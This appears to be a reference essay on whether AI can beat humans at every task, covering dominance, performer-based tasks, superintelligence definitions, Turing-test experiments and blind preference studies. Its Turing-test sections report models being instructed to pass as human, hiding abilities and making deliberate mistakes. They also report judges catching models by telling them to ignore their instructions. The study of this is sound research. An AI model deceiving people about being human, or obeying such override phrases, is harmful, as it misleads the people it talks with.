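# Tasks That Depend on Human Judgment, a Human Body or Being Human, and Whether AI Can Outperform People at Everything

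## What it means to do better than humans at every task

People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) often describe its end point as a machine that does everything at least as well as humans. That description suits most tasks, such as translation, where the result is good or bad whoever produced it. It suits other tasks badly, because success depends on who performs them. Giving blood takes a human body, and only the person who did a wrong can apologise for it as their own. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether such tasks make it impossible for a machine to outperform people at everything, or are too trivial an exception to matter.

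A machine that beat every person at every examination, including the bar examination, still could not serve as a juror in a US federal court. U.S. Courts' *Juror Qualifications, Exemptions and Excuses* says that a juror must, among other things, be a US citizen, be at least 18 and have lived mainly in the judicial district for a year. The machine would easily meet the requirement to read and write English, but it is not a citizen, and getting better at examinations would not change that. This raises the question of whether people are better than the machine at any part of jury service, or whether the law just doesn't let it serve.

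### Why people compare minds task by task

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that a mind has no single level of intelligence. If it did, what it means to do better at every task would matter less, because one could compare the machine's level with people's. They reject what they call the linear model, which places AI on a single scale from narrow AI, which does one kind of thing well, through artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, to superintelligence.

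Placing a mind on that ladder would require listing the types of task, deciding how much each type counts, measuring performance on each and combining the results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that this can be done, but they object that the answer is arbitrary. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another that is about as plausible might give a very different figure. The list also tends to favour the people who make it. Humans cannot detect electric fields in water or work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but they lose marks for this on few tests of general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also do not think that a single faculty underlies all the skills and could settle the weights. Seeing objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of intelligence, but there is little reason to treat it as the same ability as solving verbal puzzles.

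They therefore treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Since there are very many goals and environments, intelligence has very many dimensions. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than most people at others, in combinations that seem odd to us. In an earlier blog post, *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), Schwitzgebel credits Chilson with the proposal to drop the scale that runs from subhuman to superhuman.

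In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first AI to get full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). In December, Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the top score was 92.4 percent on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. These were different tests of different models, but the results suggest that success on very hard problems is a poor guide to reliability on easy ones.

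There is a mathematical version of the weighting problem. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to score an agent by its average success over all computable environments:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν)

Here π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), ν is an environment, V(π, ν) is the reward that the policy can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w(ν) is the weight of that environment. Simpler environments, meaning those that a shorter program can generate, get more weight. But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of computer can reverse the ranking of agents. AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score under its own weights, can score close to the bottom under others. Any computable policy, even "do nothing",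 can score arbitrarily close to the top. This happens when nearly all the weight is on an environment in which the agent's actions lead either to full reward forever or to none.

Leike and Hutter's proof shows that mathematics alone does not determine which weighting to use, and they knew of no successful attempt to define a natural choice. They call the computers in some of their constructions unnatural, though, so the proof does not make every weighting equally sensible.

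*Extended Intelligence* (2022) goes further and holds that one cannot compare intelligence across agents at all, because any measure of it is relative to an agent and a context. That may be right about intelligence, but comparing two agents on one task doesn't require a measure of their intelligence. For example, both can take the same exam under the same marking scheme, and one can get more answers right.

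Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that AI will probably keep some weaknesses as long as its architecture differs from ours, and that a machine better than us at virtually all intellectual tasks is much less likely than one that is better at some and worse at others. This forecast does not follow from their case against a single scale, because a machine could be better than people at every task on a list even if nobody knew how to weigh the tasks against each other.

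### Tasks, scores and dominance

Here, a task is something to be achieved under stated conditions, such as a time limit and a set of permitted tools. A success criterion is the rule for judging how well an agent has done it. The conditions matter when comparing agents. Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions in South Korea's university entrance examination, while the free version of ChatGPT answered 60 correctly. But timings, settings and access to tools differed between the models, so strictly speaking they did not all perform the same task, and the test was not a controlled ranking.

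Write s_t(A) for the score of agent A on task t. Agent A dominates agent B on a set of tasks if

- s_t(A) ≥ s_t(B) for every task t in the set, and
- s_t(A) > s_t(B) for at least one of them.

Strict dominance is the stronger relation, in which A scores higher than B on every task t in the set (s_t(A) > s_t(B)). The scores below, out of ten, are invented.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
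| Mathematics paper | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Translating a letter | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Chess problems | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Folding laundry | 4 | 3 | 9 |

A dominates B because it matches B in mathematics and does better at the other three tasks. It does not strictly dominate B, and cannot, because B already has full marks in mathematics. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A is ahead on three tasks and C is far ahead on laundry. The same is true of B and C.

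Adding up the columns would rank the agents, with 31 points for A, 27 for C and 26 for B. If laundry counts twice, C overtakes A by 36 to 35, but A stays ahead of B whatever positive weight each task gets. In general, if one agent dominates another, every scoring formula in which improvement on any task raises the score will put it ahead. If each agent is better at something, some weights put one ahead and some the other. Comparing agents by dominance therefore avoids the objection that the weights are arbitrary, but it leaves many pairs unranked. Some methods are less cautious. For example, *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also compares agents in pairs without giving each a number, but aims to determine which of the two is more intelligent overall.

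Ties like the one in the table happen in practice. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, seven of the 666 contestants at the 2026 mathematical olympiad scored the maximum 42 points, and so did systems from Huawei and RedNote. No machine can ever beat a perfect score, so none can strictly dominate those seven people on a set of tasks that includes this exam. It would be odd to read that as a lasting human advantage. Dominance without the "strict" is the more useful standard, since it requires only that the machine never does worse and sometimes does better.

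People differ in ability, so "better than humans" also needs a reference score. The most demanding choice is the best score any human gets on each task. No one person reaches that standard on every task, because the best translator is seldom the best chess player.

A claim that a machine outperforms people at every task must also specify the set of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that if the set contains every computable environment, no agent dominates any other. If any two agents, A and B, behave differently somewhere, there is a point at which they first choose different actions. One can construct an environment that leads both to that point, then gives full reward forever after B's action and nothing after any other. B does better than A there, so A does not dominate B. The reward depends only on the action, not on who takes it, so an unlimited set of tasks rules out dominance even without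 tasks that require a human, such as serving on a jury or donating blood. The claim is therefore only worth discussing for a narrower set, such as the tasks that people do or care about.

### When the score depends on the performer

Success criteria are either output-based or performer-based. Under an output-based criterion, the score on task t depends only on the output o, so s_t = f(o). Under a performer-based criterion, the score also depends on the performer A, so s_t = g(o, A), and the same output can earn different scores when different performers produce it.

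The Korean entrance examination, marked against an answer key, is output-based. A correct answer is correct whether a student or a chatbot gives it.

A jury's verdict is performer-based. *AI jury finds teen not guilty* (UNC, 2025) describes a mock trial held by the University of North Carolina's law school in October 2025, with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok serving as the jury under an imaginary 2035 statute. The defendant was a teenager accused of robbery. ChatGPT leaned towards conviction at first but changed its position during deliberations, and all three agreed on "not guilty". In the real case behind the exercise, a judge had convicted the defendant and an appeal court upheld the conviction. People can disagree about which outcome was the better judgment, but only the judge's decision had legal effect, and that would have been so even if the machines had reasoned far better.

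The olympiad is a mixed case. The organisers marked the machines' solutions, and a proof earns the same points whoever wrote it. But contestants must be under 20, and the companies received the problems only after the contestants had sat the paper. Solving the problems is therefore an output-based task, while winning as a contestant is a performer-based one. Many disputed examples also have one part that requires ability and another that requires eligibility, meaning that others allow or recognise the performer. The second part is arguably still a task, since people train for years to win titles and ordinarily speak of winning one as something a person does, though a sceptic may call it only a status.

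There are several ways in which the performer can matter:

- Some tasks consist in resembling a human, such as passing for one in conversation.
- Some have no standard beyond what people think of the result, and their opinion of a poem may change when they learn who wrote it.
- Some need a human body, as giving blood does.
- Some need legal or institutional standing, as serving on a jury does.
- Some are decisions, such as sentencing an offender, that many people think a human ought to make for moral reasons.
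- Some produce things that people value for their provenance, meaning the facts about who made them and how, as with a hand-knitted jumper.
- Some belong to one individual, such as giving that individual's consent to an operation.

Not all of these tasks exclude every machine, and some also exclude most people. For example, a Canadian lawyer who has never held US citizenship cannot sit on a US federal jury. A task is human-only if every non-human performer fails it, or scores lower on it, because the performer is not human. If the list contains even one task that all non-humans fail and some human passes, no machine dominates humans on that list.

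### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

The best-known definitions of a machine that surpasses humans differ on whether they allow such exceptions. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician Irving John Good (1965) gave the classic definition of an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This covers every intellectual activity without exception, which leaves out blood donation but includes passing for human in conversation and perhaps a juror's weighing of evidence.

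Read literally, the definition requires a machine to far outperform the best human at every activity. No machine could meet that standard, because a careful person can always force a draw at noughts and crosses. Good is unlikely to have meant this, and his argument does not require it. He reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". That step requires the machine to be better than people at designing machines, but not at other tasks such as serving on a jury.

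The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined superintelligence in at least three ways, each with a qualifier. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, required an intellect that far outdoes the most capable people in "practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, changed the phrase to "every significant cognitive domain". The definition in his 2014 book, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, refers to an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest".

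"Practically" and "virtually" allow a few exceptions. "Significant" and "of interest" allow exceptions that don't matter much, but leave open who decides which those are. Bostrom also refers to fields and domains, whereas Good refers to activities. Law is one domain containing thousands of tasks, and a machine could be far better than any lawyer across that domain and still not be allowed to serve on a jury. Even with these qualifiers, the definitions exclude some candidates. In 1998 Bostrom denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences, partly because they are not intellects and partly because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, he pointed out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

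The machine from the jury example could therefore count as superintelligent under any of Bostrom's wordings. Under Good's definition, the answer depends on whether serving as a juror is an intellectual activity or a legal status. Some later definitions used by surveys and companies exclude such tasks, so the question doesn't arise.

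## Tasks scored by resemblance to humans

Good's definition covers passing for human in conversation. Whether people have the advantage there just by being themselves depends on what "resembling a human" means. It can mean matching what a particular human did, being typical of humans in general, or convincing a judge that one is human. A machine can at best tie with the original human at the first, but it can beat real people at the other two.

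### Matching, typicality and being taken for human

Suppose the task is to give the same answers to a questionnaire as a particular woman gave. The score is −d(o, h), where h is her set of answers, o is the performer's, and d measures how far apart the two sets are. Her own answers score zero, which is the maximum. A machine can tie with her by reproducing every answer but can never beat her, which rules out strict dominance. Her husband can also do no better than tie, so the advantage does not extend to humans in general. Even she has it only on the occasion that set the standard. If she fills in the questionnaire again a month later and changes two answers, a machine with a copy of the first set will beat her when both are scored against that set.

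Without such a copy, machines have been far from a tie. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes 19 studies in which Peng and colleagues tested "digital twins", language models that try to answer as a given individual would. Although the models were given more than 500 of each person's earlier answers, their new answers correlated only weakly with the person's own (r = 0.20), and they did only modestly better than a model that knew nothing about the individual.

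In a typicality task, the target is a group's average instead of a particular person. In the example below, four people rate three things from 0 to 10, and the task is to come as close as possible to the group's average. The questions come from a 1990 paper discussed later in this section, but the ratings are invented.

| Performer | Dry leaves as hiding places | Radios as musical instruments | Pens as weapons | Total distance from average |
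|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Dev | 6 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Machine | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The averages are 4, 3 and 5, and the machine gives those answers. On each question, two of the people also match the average, but nobody matches it on all three, so the machine beats every individual.

A machine can do better than an ordinary person without matching the average rating exactly. If people's ratings have standard deviation σ, the expected squared distance of one person's rating from the average is σ². A machine that is off by b has a squared distance of b², so it does better than an ordinary person whenever b is smaller than σ. If σ is two points, a machine that is one point off on every question has an average squared distance of 1, compared with 4 for people. Over a hundred questions, it would beat nearly everyone, unless some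 people's ratings are consistently much closer to the average than others'.

A judge could notice that no real person is that average. The machine could then make its answers deviate from the average as much as a person's do, but it would lose its lead.

When the task is to be taken for human, the score is the share of judges who pick the performer as the human. This share depends on what judges expect humans to be like, so a real person can score poorly if those expectations are wrong. The rule also allows a machine to score higher than people do.

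All three criteria are output-based if the judges cannot see who produced the output. People may start with an advantage, but no machine fails simply because it isn't human, so these are not human-only tasks.

### Turing's imitation game

The best-known resemblance task is the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought was too vague to discuss. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to a judge's questions, and the judge has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the judge, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as with the man. Later in the paper he also replaced the woman with a man, which is closer to the modern version, where a judge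 has to tell a machine from a person.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. People sometimes mistake this forecast for the test's pass mark.

Typewritten answers keep bodies and voices out of the game. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. But he worried that the game was unfair to machines. He wrote that a man who tried to pass for a machine would make a "very poor showing", because slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, yet nobody would conclude that he couldn't think. Similarly, a machine might lose the game because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing called this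 objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well.

So a low score at resembling humans is weak evidence of what else a machine can or can't do. To score high, a machine may also have to hide some of its abilities. In one of Turing's sample dialogues, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but making it would help a machine pass for human.

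### Judges who pick the machine over the person

Jones and Bergen ran the game with modern systems in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), and first circulated their results in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The judge used a split screen to exchange messages with two witnesses at the same time, one human and one machine. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was human. Each participant played four rounds as a judge and four as a witness.

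Jones and Bergen tested GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B with two sets of instructions. The basic version told the model to convince the judge that it was human and gave it some background about the study. The "persona" version also told it to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included GPT-4o and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later ran a 15-minute version with another 205 people, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

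| System | Persona | Time limit | Games | Judge picked the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 5 minutes | 247 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 5 minutes | 123 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 141 | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 133 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 125 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 15 minutes | 151 | 56% |
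| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 95 | 17% |

The judge had to choose between a machine and a person, so GPT-4.5's 73 percent means that in 185 of 254 games the judge picked the machine over the actual human. In a test where the judge talks to one witness at a time, both could pass for human 73 percent of the time. GPT-4.5's result held in both groups, at 69 percent among the undergraduates and 76 percent on Prolific. GPT-5's lead over people in the longer games was smaller and only just statistically significant. ELIZA's low scores rule out the possibility that the judges were merely guessing.

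Jones and Bergen explain the apparent paradox by saying that judges compare each witness with their ideas of a human and of an AI. A machine can seem more like their idea of a human, and less like their idea of an AI, than a real person does. Knowing too much makes a witness seem less human, and a witness's lack of some piece of knowledge was one of the reasons that most often led judges to the right verdict. In UC San Diego's press release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models won by making humanlike mistakes.

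The human witnesses had no such coaching, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as the AI if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

Strictly speaking, a win rate of 73 percent also means that the machine was distinguishable from people. Its messages must have differed from theirs in some way that judges noticed and misread, since a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ from one another in this respect, and that some would beat others if they competed as witnesses. That reply seems right if the task is to be taken for human, but it would fail if the task were to match human behaviour exactly.

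Fifteen minutes is still short, and all these games were in English with participants recruited in the same two ways. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finland because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language. They set no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges who faced ChatGPT 5.2, 17 identified the human correctly in the end, 16 got it wrong and 3 were undecided.

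Colloquial Finnish misled the judges most. They cited it as a sign of a human author in 23 rounds of questioning, and were right in only 2 and wrong in 15.

The Finnish test was small, so it could have missed a modest ability to tell the model and the human apart. The researchers also told the model how long the human's answer was, so that length would not give it away. But the model wrote its own persona, following instructions it had suggested when the researchers described the experiment and asked for some. In San Diego, researchers had needed to tell the models how to seem human. By the time of the Finnish test, at least one model could work that out itself.

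Speech has been harder for machines. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that hold spoken conversations, human judges classified the dialogues correctly 73 percent of the time. Unlike GPT-4.5's 73 percent, this figure measures the judges' accuracy, so a higher number is worse for the machines. Nine AI models averaged 45 percent on the same judging task.

All these judges were ordinary people. Jones and Bergen found no sign that judges who knew about language models or often used chatbots were more accurate, but they leave expert judges, practice with feedback and games lasting hours to future work. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its instructions. Training judges to use such tricks might therefore help, though developers could presumably train models to cope with them.

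### French's argument from bodily experience

The psychologist Robert French thought that a careful judge could expose any machine that had not lived as a human. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) agreed with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but he considered the test too narrow. He illustrated this with a parable about two philosophers on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They decide to certify a machine as able to fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, bats and hummingbirds all fail. French thought Turing's test was for thinking like a human, just as the philosophers' test was for flying like a Nordic seagull.

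French's method relies on what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. One kind uses reaction times, because people recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". The day before the game, the judge measures how quickly a sample of people recognise various words after seeing others. In the game, both witnesses do the same task, and the judge picks as human the one whose times are closer to the sample's average.

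In another kind of question, the judge asks for ratings, such as how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. French thought "Flugblogs" was an awful name because it calls up words such as "ugly" and "blob", but he found "Flugly" rather sweet because "snugly" and "cuddly" outweigh "ugly". A machine could not look up these invented words, and nobody could program in every such association in advance. He added questions that use only everyday words, such as how good pens are as weapons.

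French argued that banning such questions would not help, because any question about jokes, poetry or analogies depends on the same associations. The body shapes these associations. A person with eyes on their knees would experience cycling, crawling and wearing long trousers differently, and enough questions would reveal the difference. In *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), he again concluded that no computer without human experience of the world could pass a rigorous test.

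Even if all this is right, passing for human is not a task that only humans could do. French accepted that a machine could in theory be built to fall off bicycles and taste strawberries as people do, though he did not expect it in the foreseeable future. His test detects an unusual life, whether a human or a machine has led it, so it would also catch the human with eyes on their knees. For the same reason, he had to assume that the judge, the human witness and the people in the sample all came from the same culture.

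French's scoring rule also causes a problem because the judge picks the witness who is closer to the average. The test therefore measures typicality, and the human witness is one person with individual quirks. A machine with a good estimate of the average would beat that witness, as in the table of ratings above. French's argument works only if the machine's errors are larger than the normal variation among people. He thought they would be, because "virtually the only way" to learn the strengths of human associations was to have lived as humans do.

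Language models learn from text by people who have lived that way, so the dispute is about how much of human experience gets into text. In 2001, Peter Turney tried to show that enough of it does. He claimed that a simple program could find human-like answers to French's questions by counting how often words occur together on 350 million web pages. French replied in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that the program failed even on simple questions, because it did not account for how the words in a question relate to each other or to their context. This was a fair criticism of counting words, but it applies less to models that can hold a conversation for an hour.

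Recent tests mostly go against French. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, and they suggest that models imitate such answers easily because so much has been written about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. In a Finnish test, judges did no better than chance when they relied on signs of bodily or situated experience, but they relied on such signs in only 14 rounds. In French's favor, Segersven and Henttonen cite an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

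None of these studies followed French's procedure, in which the judge polls people beforehand and compares the witnesses' answers with the results. That would be a stricter test than free conversation, since a plausible rating of pens as weapons can still be two points away from the usual one. Psychologists now use language models to produce the kind of data French had in mind. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) is a guide to using them alongside human ratings of words, and it cites research on generating recognition times. This does not establish that the estimates are close enough to beat a human witness. But French claimed that a machine without human experience would "invariably" fail, and there is much less reason to believe that now than in 1990.

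### Imitating one named person

A person can lose a contest in imitating their own style, as the novelist Graham Greene did. According to the Graham Greene Birthplace Trust's *When Graham Greene was runner up to Graham Greene*, the *New Statesman* magazine held a competition in 1949 for the best opening paragraphs of a story in his style. Greene entered under the name N. Wilkinson and came second.

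The story is true, though accounts differ on details. Futility Closet's *Self-Study* (2021) gives the pseudonym as M. Wilkinson and says that Greene was parodying his own style. Legends Revealed's *Did Graham Greene Enter and Then LOSE a "Write Like Graham Greene" Contest?* (2015) says that he sent in several entries and that the successful one was the start of a novel he had left unfinished. If that is right, the judges ranked somebody else's imitation above Greene's own writing. His entry should have won if the standard was how closely it matched his prose. But the judges had only their idea of his style to go by, and in a parody contest they may well have rewarded exaggeration.

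Wellyanto and colleagues turned this kind of imitation into a version of Turing's game in which the judges knew the person being imitated. They first tried it with ten groups of three friends. One friend was the judge, another chatted as themselves and the third pretended to be the second. The judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not reliably better than guessing.

They then built a system to imitate the study's lead author. It used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with a personality test, a description of his writing style, a 2,400-word autobiography and an archive of about 434,000 messages he had sent or received over ten years. The judges were his friends, who did not know that an AI was involved. When the system competed against another friend pretending to be him, judges took the system for the author in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed against the author himself, they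 picked him in 13 of 20 rounds.

Neither result differs reliably from chance with so few rounds. The pattern fits a machine that imitated him better than his friends could but not as well as he could play himself, though Wellyanto and colleagues offer this ordering only as a hypothesis.

The friends' comments suggest that the system overused his emojis, repeated his catchphrases and failed to push back at an insult he would have challenged. In one game the author mentioned New Orleans, which helped a friend identify him because the two had been there for a bachelor party. The system had the same exchange as input but did not take up the subject. Exaggeration that might have been harmless in a magazine competition was more of a problem with judges who had known him for two to thirteen years. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe the *Individual Turing Test*, a study in which imitations of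 one person failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers.

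## Tasks whose standard is what people think of the result

An audience can't be wrong about whether a joke amuses them in the way that a judge in Turing's game can be wrong about which witness is human. The audience's reactions decide how good the joke is. But people can set a standard without being the best at meeting it, so they won't necessarily always be the best at making jokes, writing poems or comforting someone. In several recent comparisons, judges who did not know who had written what preferred the machine's work.

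### Judges who measure and judges who decide

Philosophers call a standard response-dependent when people's reactions make something good, rather than just showing that it is. For example, a joke is funny if nearly everyone who hears it finds it funny, and there is no further fact for them to get wrong. A mathematical proof, by contrast, is valid or invalid whatever a referee thinks of it, so a referee who overlooks a gap has made a mistake.

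The classic discussion is David Hume's 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste". Hume took seriously the view that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, but he thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby alongside Milton. He proposed that the standard of taste is whatever good critics agree on. Good critics, for Hume, are people with good sense and fine perception who have had practice, have compared many works and have put their prejudices aside.

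Hume borrowed a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. The tasters acted partly as measuring instruments, since the key was there whether or not anyone tasted it. But a hint of leather is a fault in wine only because people dislike it. Similarly, some critics are better than others at noticing what is in a poem, but what they notice is a merit only if it pleases people.

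One can write a response-dependent score for an output o as

s(o) = the share of judges in group J who like o under conditions C

The result depends on which judges and conditions one picks. The criterion is output-based if the conditions hide from the judges who made the output. Otherwise, who made it can also affect their judgment.

The formula gives no advantage to performers who belong to the same group as the judges. Humans make dog food, for example, even though dogs judge how it tastes. A human comedian can test a joke on themselves, which a machine may be unable to do, but the audience may not share that one person's reaction. A system trained on ratings from thousands of people could predict the audience's reaction better, even if it found nothing funny.

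In these tasks, a machine cannot replace the audience. If the question is whether people find a joke funny, a machine's reaction doesn't count. Similarly, a diner has the final say on whether they like a meal, even though someone else may be much better at cooking it.

### Poems and prose without the author's name

In an early experiment, *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry* (2024), Porter and Machery compared work by ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath, with imitations by ChatGPT-3.5, a model now far out of date. The researchers used five fairly short and not very famous poems by each poet and the first five poems ChatGPT-3.5 produced in that poet's style. People asked to tell the two kinds apart were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities such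 as beauty, rhythm and originality. According to a press release from Nature Asia, those who knew nothing about who wrote the poems preferred the AI's. *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (2024) reports a similar result for pictures.

In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis said that ChatGPT's fifty poems contained no original thought, metaphor or phrase, with one arguable exception. Nearly all were in simple rhymed four-line stanzas. Davis found that a crude rule based on stanza and rhyme distinguished the AI's poems from the human ones about 88 percent of the time, so participants had missed an obvious difference. He agreed with Porter and Machery that people liked the AI's poems because they were easier to understand. About 90 percent of the participants read poetry a few times a year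 at most, although those with more experience did no better.

Davis thought it close to an objective truth that a real Whitman poem was far better than its imitation, but allowed that it might be perfectly reasonable to prefer the cheerful imitation. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024) commented that people's poor taste does little to weaken the result. These views are more compatible than they seem, because they concern different judges. ChatGPT-3.5 did well at pleasing people who seldom read poetry. The experiment included few people who might qualify as the kind of critic Hume described, so it leaves open whether ChatGPT-3.5 could please them.

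Davis also recalled an experiment from the 1920s in which the critic I. A. Richards gave students 13 poems without naming the poets. Some praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes, and one compared it to Keats, while a sonnet by John Donne was poorly received. Richards concluded that a hundred readers had given him a hundred different verdicts, which, if true, would mean that even literature students might share no standard for a poem to meet. However, *On Elementary Affective Decisions* describes a later statistical analysis of his data, along with two new studies of the same poems, which found significant agreement on 37 of 40 rating scales.

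Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used judges with much more training. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, they asked graduates of leading American creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on the author's complete works. The judges were 28 trained writers, who never judged their own passages, and 516 college-educated general readers. Each judge saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side, without labels, and chose one.

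An odds ratio above 1 in the table favours the AI, and one below 1 favours the human writers.

| Judges | Question | Odds ratio, prompted AI | Odds ratio, fine-tuned AI | Predicted share choosing fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |
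| General readers | Better written | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

The trained writers strongly preferred human work when the AI was given only instructions, but they preferred the AI's work after it was fine-tuned. They also agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, so their preference for the fine-tuned AI's work is the closest any of these experiments comes to Hume's joint verdict of good critics.

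The lead on quality was modest, though, and the passages were short. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the models of the time could not keep a long narrative coherent. The human writers were also imitating other people, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would have written their own stories in their own voices.

Averages can also hide disagreement. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?* (2026), 16 of 21 raters preferred AI-written titles for medical papers and five preferred the human-written ones. The AI does better if the task is to please raters on average, but if pleasing each rater is a separate task, people do better at five of the 21.

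### Messages of support

People can prefer AI's replies to those written by humans even in tasks that involve comforting others. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments in which 556 participants judged replies to ten short accounts of good and bad experiences. A version of GPT-4 wrote some of the replies. The others came first from the best five of ten people recruited online, and later from five volunteers trained to answer calls to crisis lines in Toronto. Participants who did not know the source rated the AI's replies as more compassionate and preferred them, even to those of the crisis volunteers. Participants also preferred the AI's replies when the source was labelled.

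However, the judges were onlookers rather than the people who needed support. The volunteers were trained for telephone calls, in which they can listen and respond, but the experiment compared single written replies. It therefore shows that GPT-4 was better at writing a message that strangers find compassionate, not that it was better at helping someone through a crisis.

People did slightly better than AI in *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages* (2025), a study of weight-loss coaching messages. In its second phase, participants rated the human-written messages 0.15 standard deviations more helpful. They thought half of the AI's messages were written by people, so bias against AI is unlikely to explain the difference. Ratings of the AI's messages had risen by about half a standard deviation since the first phase, while ratings of the human-written messages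 had stayed about the same.

### Models that fall short of an employer's standard

The best recent evidence for a human advantage comes from longer and more realistic work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and marks the results by the standard it applies to employees. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model had one attempt per task, about as much background information as a new employee, and no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

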